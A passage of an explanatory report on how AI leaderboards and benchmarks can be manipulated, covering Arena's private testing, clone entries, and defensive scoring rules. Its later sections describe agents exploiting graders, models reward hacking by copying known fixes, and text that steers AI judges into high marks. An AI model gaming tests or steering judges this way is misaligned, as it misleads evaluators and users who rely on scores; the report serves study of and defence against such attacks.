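Arena has kept its own promises more fully. Its policy now states that every provider may test several variants, and the public list covers models retired from battles. In 2025 it also promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The current policy applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any released model that Arena first tested anonymously. But it requires "enough fresh votes" instead of 2,000, so outsiders can't tell when the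 label should come off.

Two of Arena's rules limit selective publication. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test, so the provider can't withdraw the model after poor early results. To get a score for a model that the public can so far use only on Arena, a provider must confirm in writing that the version it plans to release elsewhere is identical. A provider can still test fifty unreleased variants first.

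A provider could easily get around a limit of three variants at a time by testing nine groups of three in turn, then choosing from all 27. Elsewhere, the paper recommends a limit per launch, which would work better. With three equally strong variants and 3,000 votes each, luck would add about 5 points to the top score, instead of the 13 expected with 27 variants.

Publishing every score would show readers how much selection took place, but it could also reveal companies' unreleased work, and they might respond by testing elsewhere. Willison suggests a footnote for each leading model with the number of variants tested and their scores. The number alone would let readers estimate the effect of luck. To estimate the real gain as well, they would need the spread of the scores, which Arena could publish without identifying the variants.

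### Who pays the organiser

Arena has commercial reasons to keep private testing available. It has raised $450 million in three funding rounds. The first raised $100 million in May 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The second raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to its law firm, Cooley (*LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A*, 2026). The third raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

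Arena's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $30 million in January to $100 million in June 2026. Constantin attributes this growth to Arena's paid evaluation service. Arena launched the service in September 2025 for AI developers and other businesses, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, says that customers pay Arena according to usage, including the number of evaluation campaigns, battles and votes. Arena therefore earns more when AI companies test more. A strict limit on private variants could reduce its income if the limit applied to paid evaluations.

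There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a rank for a paying customer. Arena allowed private testing well before it sold evaluations, so those sales can't be why the practice began. But the revenue from evaluations now gives Arena a reason to keep the rules loose and avoid upsetting the companies it ranks. Investors have a similar interest because Arena's value depends on those sales.

One safeguard would be to separate the people who sell evaluations from those who set the ranking rules. Arena could also disclose which ranked companies pay it and whether payment affects how many variants they can test. Readers could then check whether customers' models received more battles or were retired later.

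### What outsiders can check

Arena publishes its ranking code, Arena-Rank, and says anyone can use it with the released data to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the formulas, see how a different correction for style would change the rankings, and run the fragility tests described earlier.

But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes. If it released a random tenth, a model with 43,000 votes would have about 4,300 in the public data, and the 95% confidence interval for its score would widen from about ±3 points to ±10. An outsider could confirm that a leading model belonged near the top, but not whether it ranked sixth or tenth. If Arena didn't choose the votes at random, even the broad comparison could be misleading.

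The researchers also found that Arena removed private battles and duplicate prompts from the data it released in 2025. Outsiders therefore couldn't use those files to count private variants or measure how often they appeared. They also can't tell from the ranking code whether a filter wrongly discarded votes before the calculation began.

Since July 2025, Arena has recorded changes to its methods in a public log. When a model's rank jumps, readers can check the log for a scoring change that week, but they won't find changes that Arena left out. Arena could also omit models from its public list of retired models, although anyone can check for this by looking for models that are missing from both the list and recent battles.

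Arena lets the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. Arena's policy doesn't require the provider to publish the prompt or give it to ordinary customers. A provider could therefore raise a model's score with instructions that most of its users never receive.

The best outside evidence about private testing came from collecting battles directly, and others could repeat that work. A sample of 150 battles a day is enough to notice a model that appears in a third of them, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often a model appears when the true share is 5%. Sampling battles also can't reveal the private scores. To check those, an independent auditor would need access to Arena's full records, including every private trial, the votes its filters removed and the payments it received from the companies on the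 leaderboard.

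## Duplicate and rival entries

Even if Arena published the results of every private trial, a provider could still enter the same model twice in public. The two copies would get different scores by chance, as Cohere's two identical entries did, and the provider could advertise the higher one.

A provider can also gain by entering a model that will never rank highly. If the provider's main model beats the new one more reliably than a rival model does, the new battles help the main model overtake that rival.

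### What a second copy does

Hays and colleagues analysed cloning under conditions that favour the organiser. In their setup, votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and every entry is public. The only source of error is the limited number of votes. Each provider has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. It wants one of its models to rank first on the leaderboards it cares about, which might cover all models, only open-weight ones, or only those below a certain price.

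An extra copy gives the provider another chance of a lucky score, which the researchers call the "lottery ticket" effect. If two clones have 1,000 votes each, the higher-scoring one will on average score about 6 points above its true strength. With 43,000 votes each, the excess is only about 1 point. That was the average number of votes for models on Arena's Text leaderboard in November 2026.

The copy also adds new battles, which change the other models' scores. The models it meets, including the original, lose more often to a strong copy than to a weak one. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the provider, but Hays and colleagues proved that it becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

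Cloning therefore helps a provider when luck can still decide who comes first. The model must have a real chance of winning a leaderboard that matters to the provider, and a real chance must remain that none of the provider's models wins it. The researchers proved that under these conditions, with enough models and enough votes per pair, adding another copy raises the provider's expected payoff. Cloning a model that has no chance of winning, or one that is certain to win, gains the provider nothing.

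Suppose ten providers each enter one model, all equally good, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one provider enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. With ten copies, it rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, Hays and colleagues simulated new votes, treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added between one and five clones of each model and recorded the rank of each model's best copy. On the Coding, Expert and Multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, a single clone raised some models by about eight places on average. Further clones raised them more, but by gradually smaller amounts.

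Gains were much smaller on the Text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing on any leaderboard, partly because scores are more spread out at the extremes. The models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores.

The simulation gave every clone a full set of extra votes. On a real site, clones would take battles away from other models, making all scores noisier. Entering a clone is also cheap, since answering 43,000 prompts would cost about $63 at the price in the earlier cost example.

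### You-Rank-We-Rank

An organiser can't easily ban clones, because it often can't inspect a proprietary model's internals and a provider can disguise a copy with small changes. Hays and colleagues instead designed a scoring method, You-Rank-We-Rank, that makes clones nearly useless without identifying them.

Each provider submits a ranking of its own models, and the organiser fits the Bradley-Terry scores as usual. The software then adjusts each score:

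adjusted score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its provider ranked above it

The provider's top choice always keeps its score. If a provider ranks its models in the order X, Y, Z and they score 1,520, 1,490 and 1,505, the software lowers Z's score to 1,490 and leaves the other two unchanged. The organiser ranks all providers' models by their adjusted scores.

If a provider enters two clones, each with a true score of 1,500, chance might give one 1,510 and the other 1,490. The provider has to choose its favourite without knowing which will score higher.

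| Favourite's score | Other clone's score | Best score now | Best score if disagreements are averaged | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,510 |
| 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,510 | 1,500 | 1,490 |
| Average | | 1,510 | 1,505 | 1,500 |

Under the current method, the provider always gets the lucky score. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, it gets the lucky and unlucky scores equally often, so its average is the same as with one entry. The software takes the lowest score because, as the middle column shows, averaging would remove only half the benefit of cloning in an arena. A similar system, tested at the machine learning conference ICML, asks authors to rank their own papers and in effect averages the scores when reviewers disagree with the author.

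The method doesn't remove the new competitor effect, so a small incentive remains. Hays and colleagues put the most a provider can gain by departing from one entry per distinct model at

maximum gain ≈ constant / √s

where s is the number of votes per pair, and a gain of 1 means going from winning none of the leaderboards the provider values to winning all of them. Quadrupling the votes halves the limit. But the formula doesn't say how large the gain is at, for example, 30 votes per pair, because the constant is unspecified. The proof also needs a large number of models, since part of the limit shrinks only as more models enter.

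In simulations with You-Rank-We-Rank, the average gain from a clone was about zero, though some models still rose by up to about two places.

The method can also make the ranking more accurate, because providers know things about their models that the votes don't show. If every provider ranks its models correctly, the largest error in any model's score can't increase. In the simulations, the ranking also moved closer to the true order, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. This improvement usually persisted when the researchers added mistakes to the providers' rankings, and disappeared only when the mistakes amounted to roughly one swap per model.

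### Where the method could fail

Providers may not know which of their models voters will prefer, but they could find out through private testing, as long as the organiser discarded the trial votes. Hays and colleagues also propose applying a provider's own ranking of its models only where the models' confidence intervals overlap. Once there were enough votes to separate two models, the votes would determine their order.

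A provider may also have a reason to submit a false ranking. Suppose its closed model is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open-weight model has a chance of leading a leaderboard. If the provider honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open-weight model's score. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids this risk. Adjusting scores separately within each leaderboard removes the incentive, but two models might then appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which could confuse readers.

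Timing is a harder problem because the analysis assumes that all models enter together, whereas providers add models to Arena throughout the year. Hays and colleagues warn that a provider could enter a clone, look at its score, and then enter another above it, repeating this until one scores too high by chance. With 3,000 votes per clone, about one in 18 would score at least 10 points too high. Generating the answers for 18 attempts would cost about $80. The extra points would fade, but the provider might need them only for a launch or a bet. An organiser could accept new entries only on set dates, which would limit the number of attempts but delay the ranking of new models.

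The organiser also has to know which models belong to the same provider. A company that enters a clone through a subsidiary or a friendly start-up gets a second chance at a high ranking, because the software treats the two entries as belonging to different providers. This is a Sybil attack that uses multiple providers instead of multiple voters. It should be harder to carry out, since an organiser deals with far fewer providers than voters and can ask for company records.

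### Raising one model by adding another

Hays and colleagues assume that a better model has a better chance against every opponent. Real models have particular strengths and weaknesses, which makes strategic nomination possible. For example, if B narrowly leads A, entering C could reverse their order.

| Model | Wins against the other | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 118 of 200 |
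| B | 52 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 112 of 200 |

Adding C moves A ahead of B into first place, because A then has more wins in total. Each further copy of C adds ten wins to A's lead over B. More votes would weaken the effect of a clone, but they don't help here, because A really is better than B at beating C.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on their Arena dataset of 55 models. For each target, they found the model whose duplication would help it most and added up to ten copies of that model. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but most models rose one to seven places. As with strategic voting, models gained most when many rivals scored slightly above them.

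These gains are probably too high. The researchers gave each copy the same battle results as the original, including any lucky ones, and chose the most helpful model after seeing those results. The dataset averages only about 70 votes per pair, so a model's win rate against an opponent could easily be off by six percentage points. A real copy would produce new results, so part of the advantage would disappear.

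Ten copies also made up 15% of the entries in the enlarged dataset. On a leaderboard with 427 other models, they would make up just over 2%. A provider would need nearly 80 copies to reach the same share, and an organiser would almost certainly notice that many. However, a provider could design a model for the purpose instead of copying an existing one, for example by making it strong where a rival is weak.

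When the researchers added both copies and prompts that suited the target, one model rose 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. The combined attack may also amplify the effect of luck twice. Strategic prompting required at least 20 battles in a language, but ten copies of a model turn two of its battles into 22, so a language with almost no real data could qualify. The researchers might then copy its few results thousands of times.

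### Effects without a manipulator

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how much existing models affect one another's ranks. They removed one family of models at a time, such as all the Claude models, and checked how the order of the remaining models changed. Removing a family could move another model up or down by one to four places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because the best of them had taken part in 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the next most active model.

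Some of these shifts occurred only because removing a family also removes many votes. When the researchers removed the same number of battles at random, they reproduced some of the shifts. But the boosts that other models got from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than random removal could explain.

For 42% of models, there was a single other model whose presence raised their rank by at least one place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone raised six models by one to three places.

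These results are better evidence than the ten-copy experiment because they use real entries and no duplicated battles. They also show why an organiser can't infer manipulation from an entry's effect. Entering Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped those six models, but Anthropic presumably didn't enter it for that reason.

### Giving some wins more weight

To weaken strategic nomination, Fleisig and colleagues borrowed the harmonic count from elections. In a Borda count, the steps between places are equal, so a rival loses as many points when pushed from second to third as when pushed from first to second. A harmonic count gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, which makes the lower places matter much less.

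Arena voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers first ranked the models by their head-to-head results. They then gave each model's wins the weight

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

where r is the model's rank and β sets the strength of the correction. Finally, they fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted wins. When β is 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts as 1, a win by the second as 0.625 and a win by the tenth as 0.325.

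| β | Average of the models' best possible gains | Largest gain | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fit) | 2.74 places | 15 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | About 5 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | About 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | About 110 |

The last column, which is out of 1,485 pairs, is calculated from the rank correlations the researchers reported. They prefer 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowers both gains and changes the original order about half as much. They compared the settings on a single dataset, so the best value for another arena could differ.

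With these weights, readers could also no longer use the gap between two scores to calculate how often one model beats the other. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, a β of 0.75 lowers the second-ranked model's score by 82 points relative to the first, and the tenth's by 195. Both shifts are larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November list, so the initial head-to-head ranking would largely determine the final ranking near the top.

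### Kiribati and Nauru

A voting rule that lets each voter name only one favourite discourages extra candidates, because similar candidates split the vote. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated eight voting rules and found that this rule was the most vulnerable to strategic exit, in which a losing candidate leaves the race to change who wins. Under a Borda count, however, extra candidates can help their allies.

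Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, describes how members of parliament in Kiribati used a Borda count to choose presidential candidates until 2002. Each member ranked four people, who received 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the four with the highest totals went on to a national election. In 1991, the government and a group of independents agreed to support each other's candidates and give their lower preferences to people who posed no threat. Two of these "dummy" candidates qualified without any first-choice votes, while the popular opposition leader, Teburoro Tito, was eliminated.

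Nauru has used harmonic weights for its parliamentary elections since 1971. The table applies them to the Kiribati votes.

| Candidate | First-choice votes | Points in Kiribati | Points with Nauru's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | 16 | 78 | 19.3 |
| Roniti Teiwaki | 12 | 69 | 16.6 |
| Boanareke Boanareke (dummy) | 0 | 68 | 11.3 |
| Beniamina Tinga (dummy) | 0 | 63 | 10.8 |
| Teburoro Tito | 10 | 53 | 12.2 |

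With Nauru's weights, Tito would have come third and qualified in place of Tinga. The members might have voted differently under other rules, but the same plan would have failed.

There is less evidence from Nauru's own elections. Fleisig and colleagues cite research suggesting that strategic voting and nomination are far less effective there than in Kiribati. But Reilly found only that there was no evidence yet of seriously harmful strategic voting in Nauru, and added that there was little evidence of its absence. According to Roland Kun, a Nauruan member of parliament, factions run "buffer candidates" to lower their main rivals' totals.

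The comparison is weak evidence that harmonic weights would protect an arena, because the two countries differ in more than their weights. In Kiribati, 41 politicians voted and could easily make a deal, while most districts in Nauru have a few hundred voters, who would find it harder to coordinate. An arena provider doesn't need a deal, because it can enter the extra models itself.

### Simpler rules

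A limit on entries per provider would reduce the number of chances each provider has to win. In the example with ten equal providers, a limit of three would cut one provider's highest possible chance of winning from 53%, with ten copies, to 25%. But the limit would also exclude useful models from companies that offer a wide range. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI released open-weight models that were clearly weaker than its best closed ones, and it later entered them on Arena. People looking for a model they can download would want to see them ranked.

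A rule of one entry per model avoids this problem, but the organiser would have to decide when two models are the same. The organiser could train a program to tell their answers apart and treat the program's failure as a sign of cloning. However, Sun and colleagues found that distinct models trained on the same dialogues can be hard to tell apart, so the organiser could wrongly accuse honest providers. A provider could also defeat the test by giving each copy a different style.

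The organiser could instead ask each provider to name one main entry per leaderboard before voting starts. Only main entries could compete for first place, but readers could still see the other models' scores. This would remove most of the benefit of cloning and be easier to explain than You-Rank-We-Rank. As with You-Rank-We-Rank, the organiser would have to stop providers from changing their choice after seeing the results.

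None of these rules fully prevents strategic nomination, since one well-chosen entry can be enough. Fleisig and colleagues suggest blocking the submission of many similar models at once, which would stop an attack with ten copies but not with one. A stronger defence would be to score every model only on its battles against a fixed panel of opponents. In the earlier example, C's arrival would then leave A and B where they were. However, the organiser would have to choose a panel, which could favour some providers, and replace old members as models improve.

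Another option is to count each family of models as a single opponent, however many members it has. Ten copies of C would then help A no more than one would. It is hard to decide which models belong to a family, especially when one company modifies another's open-weight model.

An organiser can run the family-removal test without deciding whether any entry is a clone or why a provider submitted it. The organiser could remove each provider's models in turn, recalculate the ranking each time, and publish the range of places each model held. Readers could then see whether a model leads only when another provider's models are included.

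## Fixed tests and automatic scoring as alternatives

An organiser could prevent false votes by dropping voting and returning to fixed questions that a computer marks. Nobody could then vote under false names or flood the benchmark with prompts that suit one model. But the ranking would depend entirely on the marking and the secrecy of the answers, so manipulators would attack those instead.

The simplest scoring program compares each answer with a key. For coding and other practical work, a program tests what the model produced, for example by running the software it repaired. For open-ended questions, a second AI model usually judges the answers. Answer keys can leak, testing programs can have bugs, and clever wording can fool an AI judge.

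Moving an arena ranking takes more false votes as the number of real votes rises, but an attacker who exploits one flaw in a fixed test's shared marking program can get a model credit for 500 tasks with no more effort than for one.

### The Berkeley audit

Program tests are a common way to rank AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating a computer. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's automated agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing.

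*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team's own paper, describes a larger audit using BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, and only AgentBench stayed below 90%. OSWorld was among the nine, so the first attack's 73% score on it in April probably reflects the limits of that attack more than the benchmark's resistance.

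The researchers found 219 flaws and sorted them into eight classes.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the solutions in its files or online |
| Running untrusted code | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplied |
| Instructions to the judge | Text in the agent's answer steers an AI judge |
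| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Accepting altered results | The grader relies on output that the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Poor isolation and accepting altered results did the most damage, because they usually exposed every task. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents must fix real software bugs, and the benchmark then runs tests on the repaired program. One nine-line file, submitted in place of a repair, made every test report a pass.

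### Shortcuts in real runs

BenchJack was told to cheat and could read the benchmark's code, so its scores show what is possible, not how inflated published scores are. But some agents also take shortcuts in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's version history. Counting those tasks as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

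Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-software company Cursor, examined Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. It might have solved some of those tasks anyway, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers sealed the version history and restricted internet access, so at least part of the score depended on looking up fixes.

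A shortcut like this makes the ranking wrong even if the provider didn't intend it, though in that case it isn't manipulation as defined here. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* makes a similar distinction. An attempt scores zero if the model exploits a loophole on its own, but the organisers remove the whole entry if the people who submitted the model gave it an unfair advantage. The organisers removed an agent called OB-1 because its program contained encrypted solutions, and its developer publicly apologised. They also removed an agent whose developer had uploaded the tests with it, which the developer said was an accident.

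Terminal-Bench now requires a step-by-step record of every successful attempt and uses an AI judge to search these records for cheating. The judge can miss some cheating, but outsiders can also check the records. Votes in an arena can't be checked this way, because a false vote looks the same as an honest one.

### How well repairs hold

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. When they ran BenchJack again, it found new exploits, and the patches had cut its success rate by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had sound designs, with good isolation between agent and grader. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. A different attacker might still find exploits on those two that BenchJack missed.

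SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable to manipulation after patching. The researchers concluded that code patches can't fix a design that lets the agent access the grader, and that the organiser has to separate the two.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues tested that approach on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). They moved the grader to a separate environment and copied over only the files it needed for grading. One AI model then searched for remaining exploits while another repaired them, and further checks confirmed that honest solutions still passed. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded before and after these changes.

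| Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separation | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheats using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheats after reading the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solves the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The repairs worked well against an attacker who couldn't see the grader's code, but poorly against one who could. An organiser that keeps the code private to deter cheats makes it harder for outsiders to check the scoring.

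The attacker's knowledge may also explain why estimates for Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ so much. In June, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported that models given only the task description could cheat on 13 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. BenchJack, which could read the code, cheated on nearly all of them. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported 47, also without access to the grader's code. The June and October papers both report 3,632 successful attacks across five benchmarks, so the rise from 13 to 47 probably comes from how they assigned overlapping tasks to benchmarks rather than from better attackers.

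When tasks share one grader, both attacks and repairs take less effort. On KernelBench, whose tasks share a grader, Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to zero. However, they had checked the repairs against only one reference solution per task, and the new grader also blocked a legitimate programming technique, so a model would have lost points for using it.

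Several organisers have since repaired their benchmarks. Terminal-Bench adopted an earlier version of the attack-and-repair method for its audits. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in May, many after reports from users. For version 4.0, it fixed another 19 and removed eight, two of them because their solutions were public. Readers can now see from its new numbering system when a change requires the organisers to re-mark old answers or rerun the models. Without re-marking or reruns, scores obtained through a loophole would stay on the leaderboard after the loophole had closed.

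*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a verified edition of SWE-bench Pro without the leftover version history and hidden tests that agents could read, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents another repaired edition. Model developers have also repaired benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes loopholes in all four agent benchmarks that the Laguna team used. The team patched them and sent the repairs to the organisers.

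A secure grader can still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents in that study date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer ones may do better. A developer could still train a model to pass the tests without making its code more acceptable.

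### Fooling an AI judge

An AI judge decides every comparison, so someone who finds wording that fools it can win on nearly every question, whereas fooling one visitor to an arena gains only one vote.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Answers that simply asked for a high mark won less than 1% of the time. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge model's instructions, so the judge failed to identify which text it was supposed to mark. The researchers didn't need to see the test questions to write it.

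A judge model can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has been given the correct one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted responses such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, GPT-o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. Larger judges weren't always more reliable, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted it 67% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter version 12%.

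The researchers then trained two judges on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong. The judges' error rates on such responses fell to nearly zero on most of the test questions, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human markers. This training addressed only one known trick, and an attacker can look for others.

More recent work describes automated searches for such tricks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers JudgeDeceiver, an attack program that finds winning text without seeing the competing answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a study in which such attacks could make judges label every harmful answer as safe. It also reports that combining several judges gives only partial protection. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), filters used one at a time let a significant share of attacks through.

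The judges in the two detailed experiments are now old, and the strongest ones tested in 2025 were much harder to fool, so today's best judges may resist these particular tricks. People can also spot the crude attacks easily if the organiser publishes the answers, because a null model's output doesn't address the question. A subtle appeal to the judge within an answer that does address the question would be much harder to notice.

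### Hidden answers and repeated attempts

Keeping the answer key secret doesn't fully protect it, because every published score reveals something about it. Machine-learning competitions on sites such as Kaggle have this problem, since participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Someone can submit many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keep those that score slightly above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated this on 1,000 questions, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The participant had learned nothing about the subject and would still get only half of new questions right.

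With k submissions and n questions, the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k / n). To limit it, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed showing participants a new score only when they have clearly improved:

if new score > best score shown so far + η, show the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η

otherwise, show the previous best again

Here η is the step size. With a step of one point, a participant whose submissions score 70.0, 70.6, 69.8 and 71.2 would see 70, 70, 70 and 71. The participant never sees the small rises and falls that the random-guessing attack relies on. Because each rise must be at least one point, the displayed score can rise only about 100 times, so even a million submissions reveal little.

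Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the displayed best score is very likely to be at most

constant × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 13%, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold. They also proved that, with k submissions and n questions, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n).

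The rule did little harm to honest participants. When the researchers applied a version of it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking hardly changed. In a simulated attack, the displayed scores stayed close to the true ones.

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the full formula allows an error of about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence. As a rough guide, Zheng suggests 1,000 questions for ten-point steps and a million for one-point steps. The two models compared earlier on the refined Humanity's Last Exam were 0.9 points apart on 1,000 questions, so a Ladder with ten-point steps would show them as tied.

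False accounts also weaken the Ladder. Zheng showed that if one participant controls M accounts, the limit becomes

constant × (M × log k / n)^(1/3)

Eight accounts therefore double it, and someone who uses a new account for every submission gets as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that applies the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each participant. To take a place, a new model must then beat the model holding it by a clear margin, however many accounts the submitter has. The drawback is that an honest model stays below its rival if it is only slightly better.

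Kaggle also holds back part of the test for a final ranking after the competition closes. This works well for a single competition, but a permanent leaderboard would need new questions for each round. The provider of a closed language model can also keep the questions it receives and train its next model on them, as it can with Arena's prompts.

### Tasks as voters

When a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train on them from the start. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It treats each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores, and the leaderboard as the result of the election.

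The result mentioned earlier is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter decide the outcome sometimes rewards a strategic vote. Tasks have no preferences to misreport, so the theorem doesn't directly cover training on a benchmark, which is closer to buying votes. It also doesn't measure how much money or effort manipulation takes, which an organiser needs to know.

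The researchers assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged. They calculated the fewest tasks each model would need to train on to rank first on BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) and on MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models). The table gives the median across models.

| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
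| Plain average of scores | 13 tasks (54%) | 16 subjects (28%) |
| Median score | 12 (50%) | 23 (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50%) | 29 (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 (92%) | 44.5 (78%) |

Pairwise majority ranks a model first if, against each rival, it does at least as well on at least half the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

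Mean win rate resists manipulation well because a perfect score on a task counts for no more than a narrow win, which limits what a developer can gain from any one task. Suppose a middling model scores 40% on each of 24 tasks and beats half the other models, while the leader scores 70% and beats 95% of them. Under the plain average, the model trails by 30 points per task, or 720 in total. If training on a task raises its score there to 100%, it gains 60 points each time and catches up after 12 tasks. Under mean win rate, it trails by 0.45 per task, or 10.8 in total. Reaching first place on a task adds only 0.5, so it needs 22 tasks.

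The medians describe mid-ranked models, but the developers most likely to cheat for first place already have strong ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach first place under the plain average by training on five or fewer tasks, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Mean win rate still makes cheating harder for models near the top, but no more than pairwise majority.

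The number of tasks is also an imperfect measure of the effort manipulation takes. If all 24 are public, training on 22 may take little more effort than training on 13, and a developer who trains on all of them can defeat any of these rules. Requiring more tasks mainly gives investigators more chances to find test data in the model's training data. However, assuming perfect scores after training favours the developer, since real training might achieve less and could lower the model's other scores.

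### Why a hard calculation is little protection

The researchers also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate. No known method solves every case quickly as the number of tasks grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

NP-hardness offers little protection in practice because it describes the worst cases among problems of any size. BIG-Bench Hard has only 24 tasks, which can form about 16.8 million different sets, few enough for an ordinary computer to check them all. For MMLU's 57 subjects, the researchers found exact answers with standard optimisation software. A developer could also use any set it can afford, even if it isn't the cheapest.

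### Comparing rules across attacks

When no two models tie on a task, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as a Borda count, so adding a model can change the order of the others, as it can in an arena. The plain average doesn't have this weakness.

| Aggregation rule | Tasks to train on (BIG-Bench Hard) | Effect of adding another model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54% | Other models keep their order |
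| Median score | 50% | Other models keep their order |
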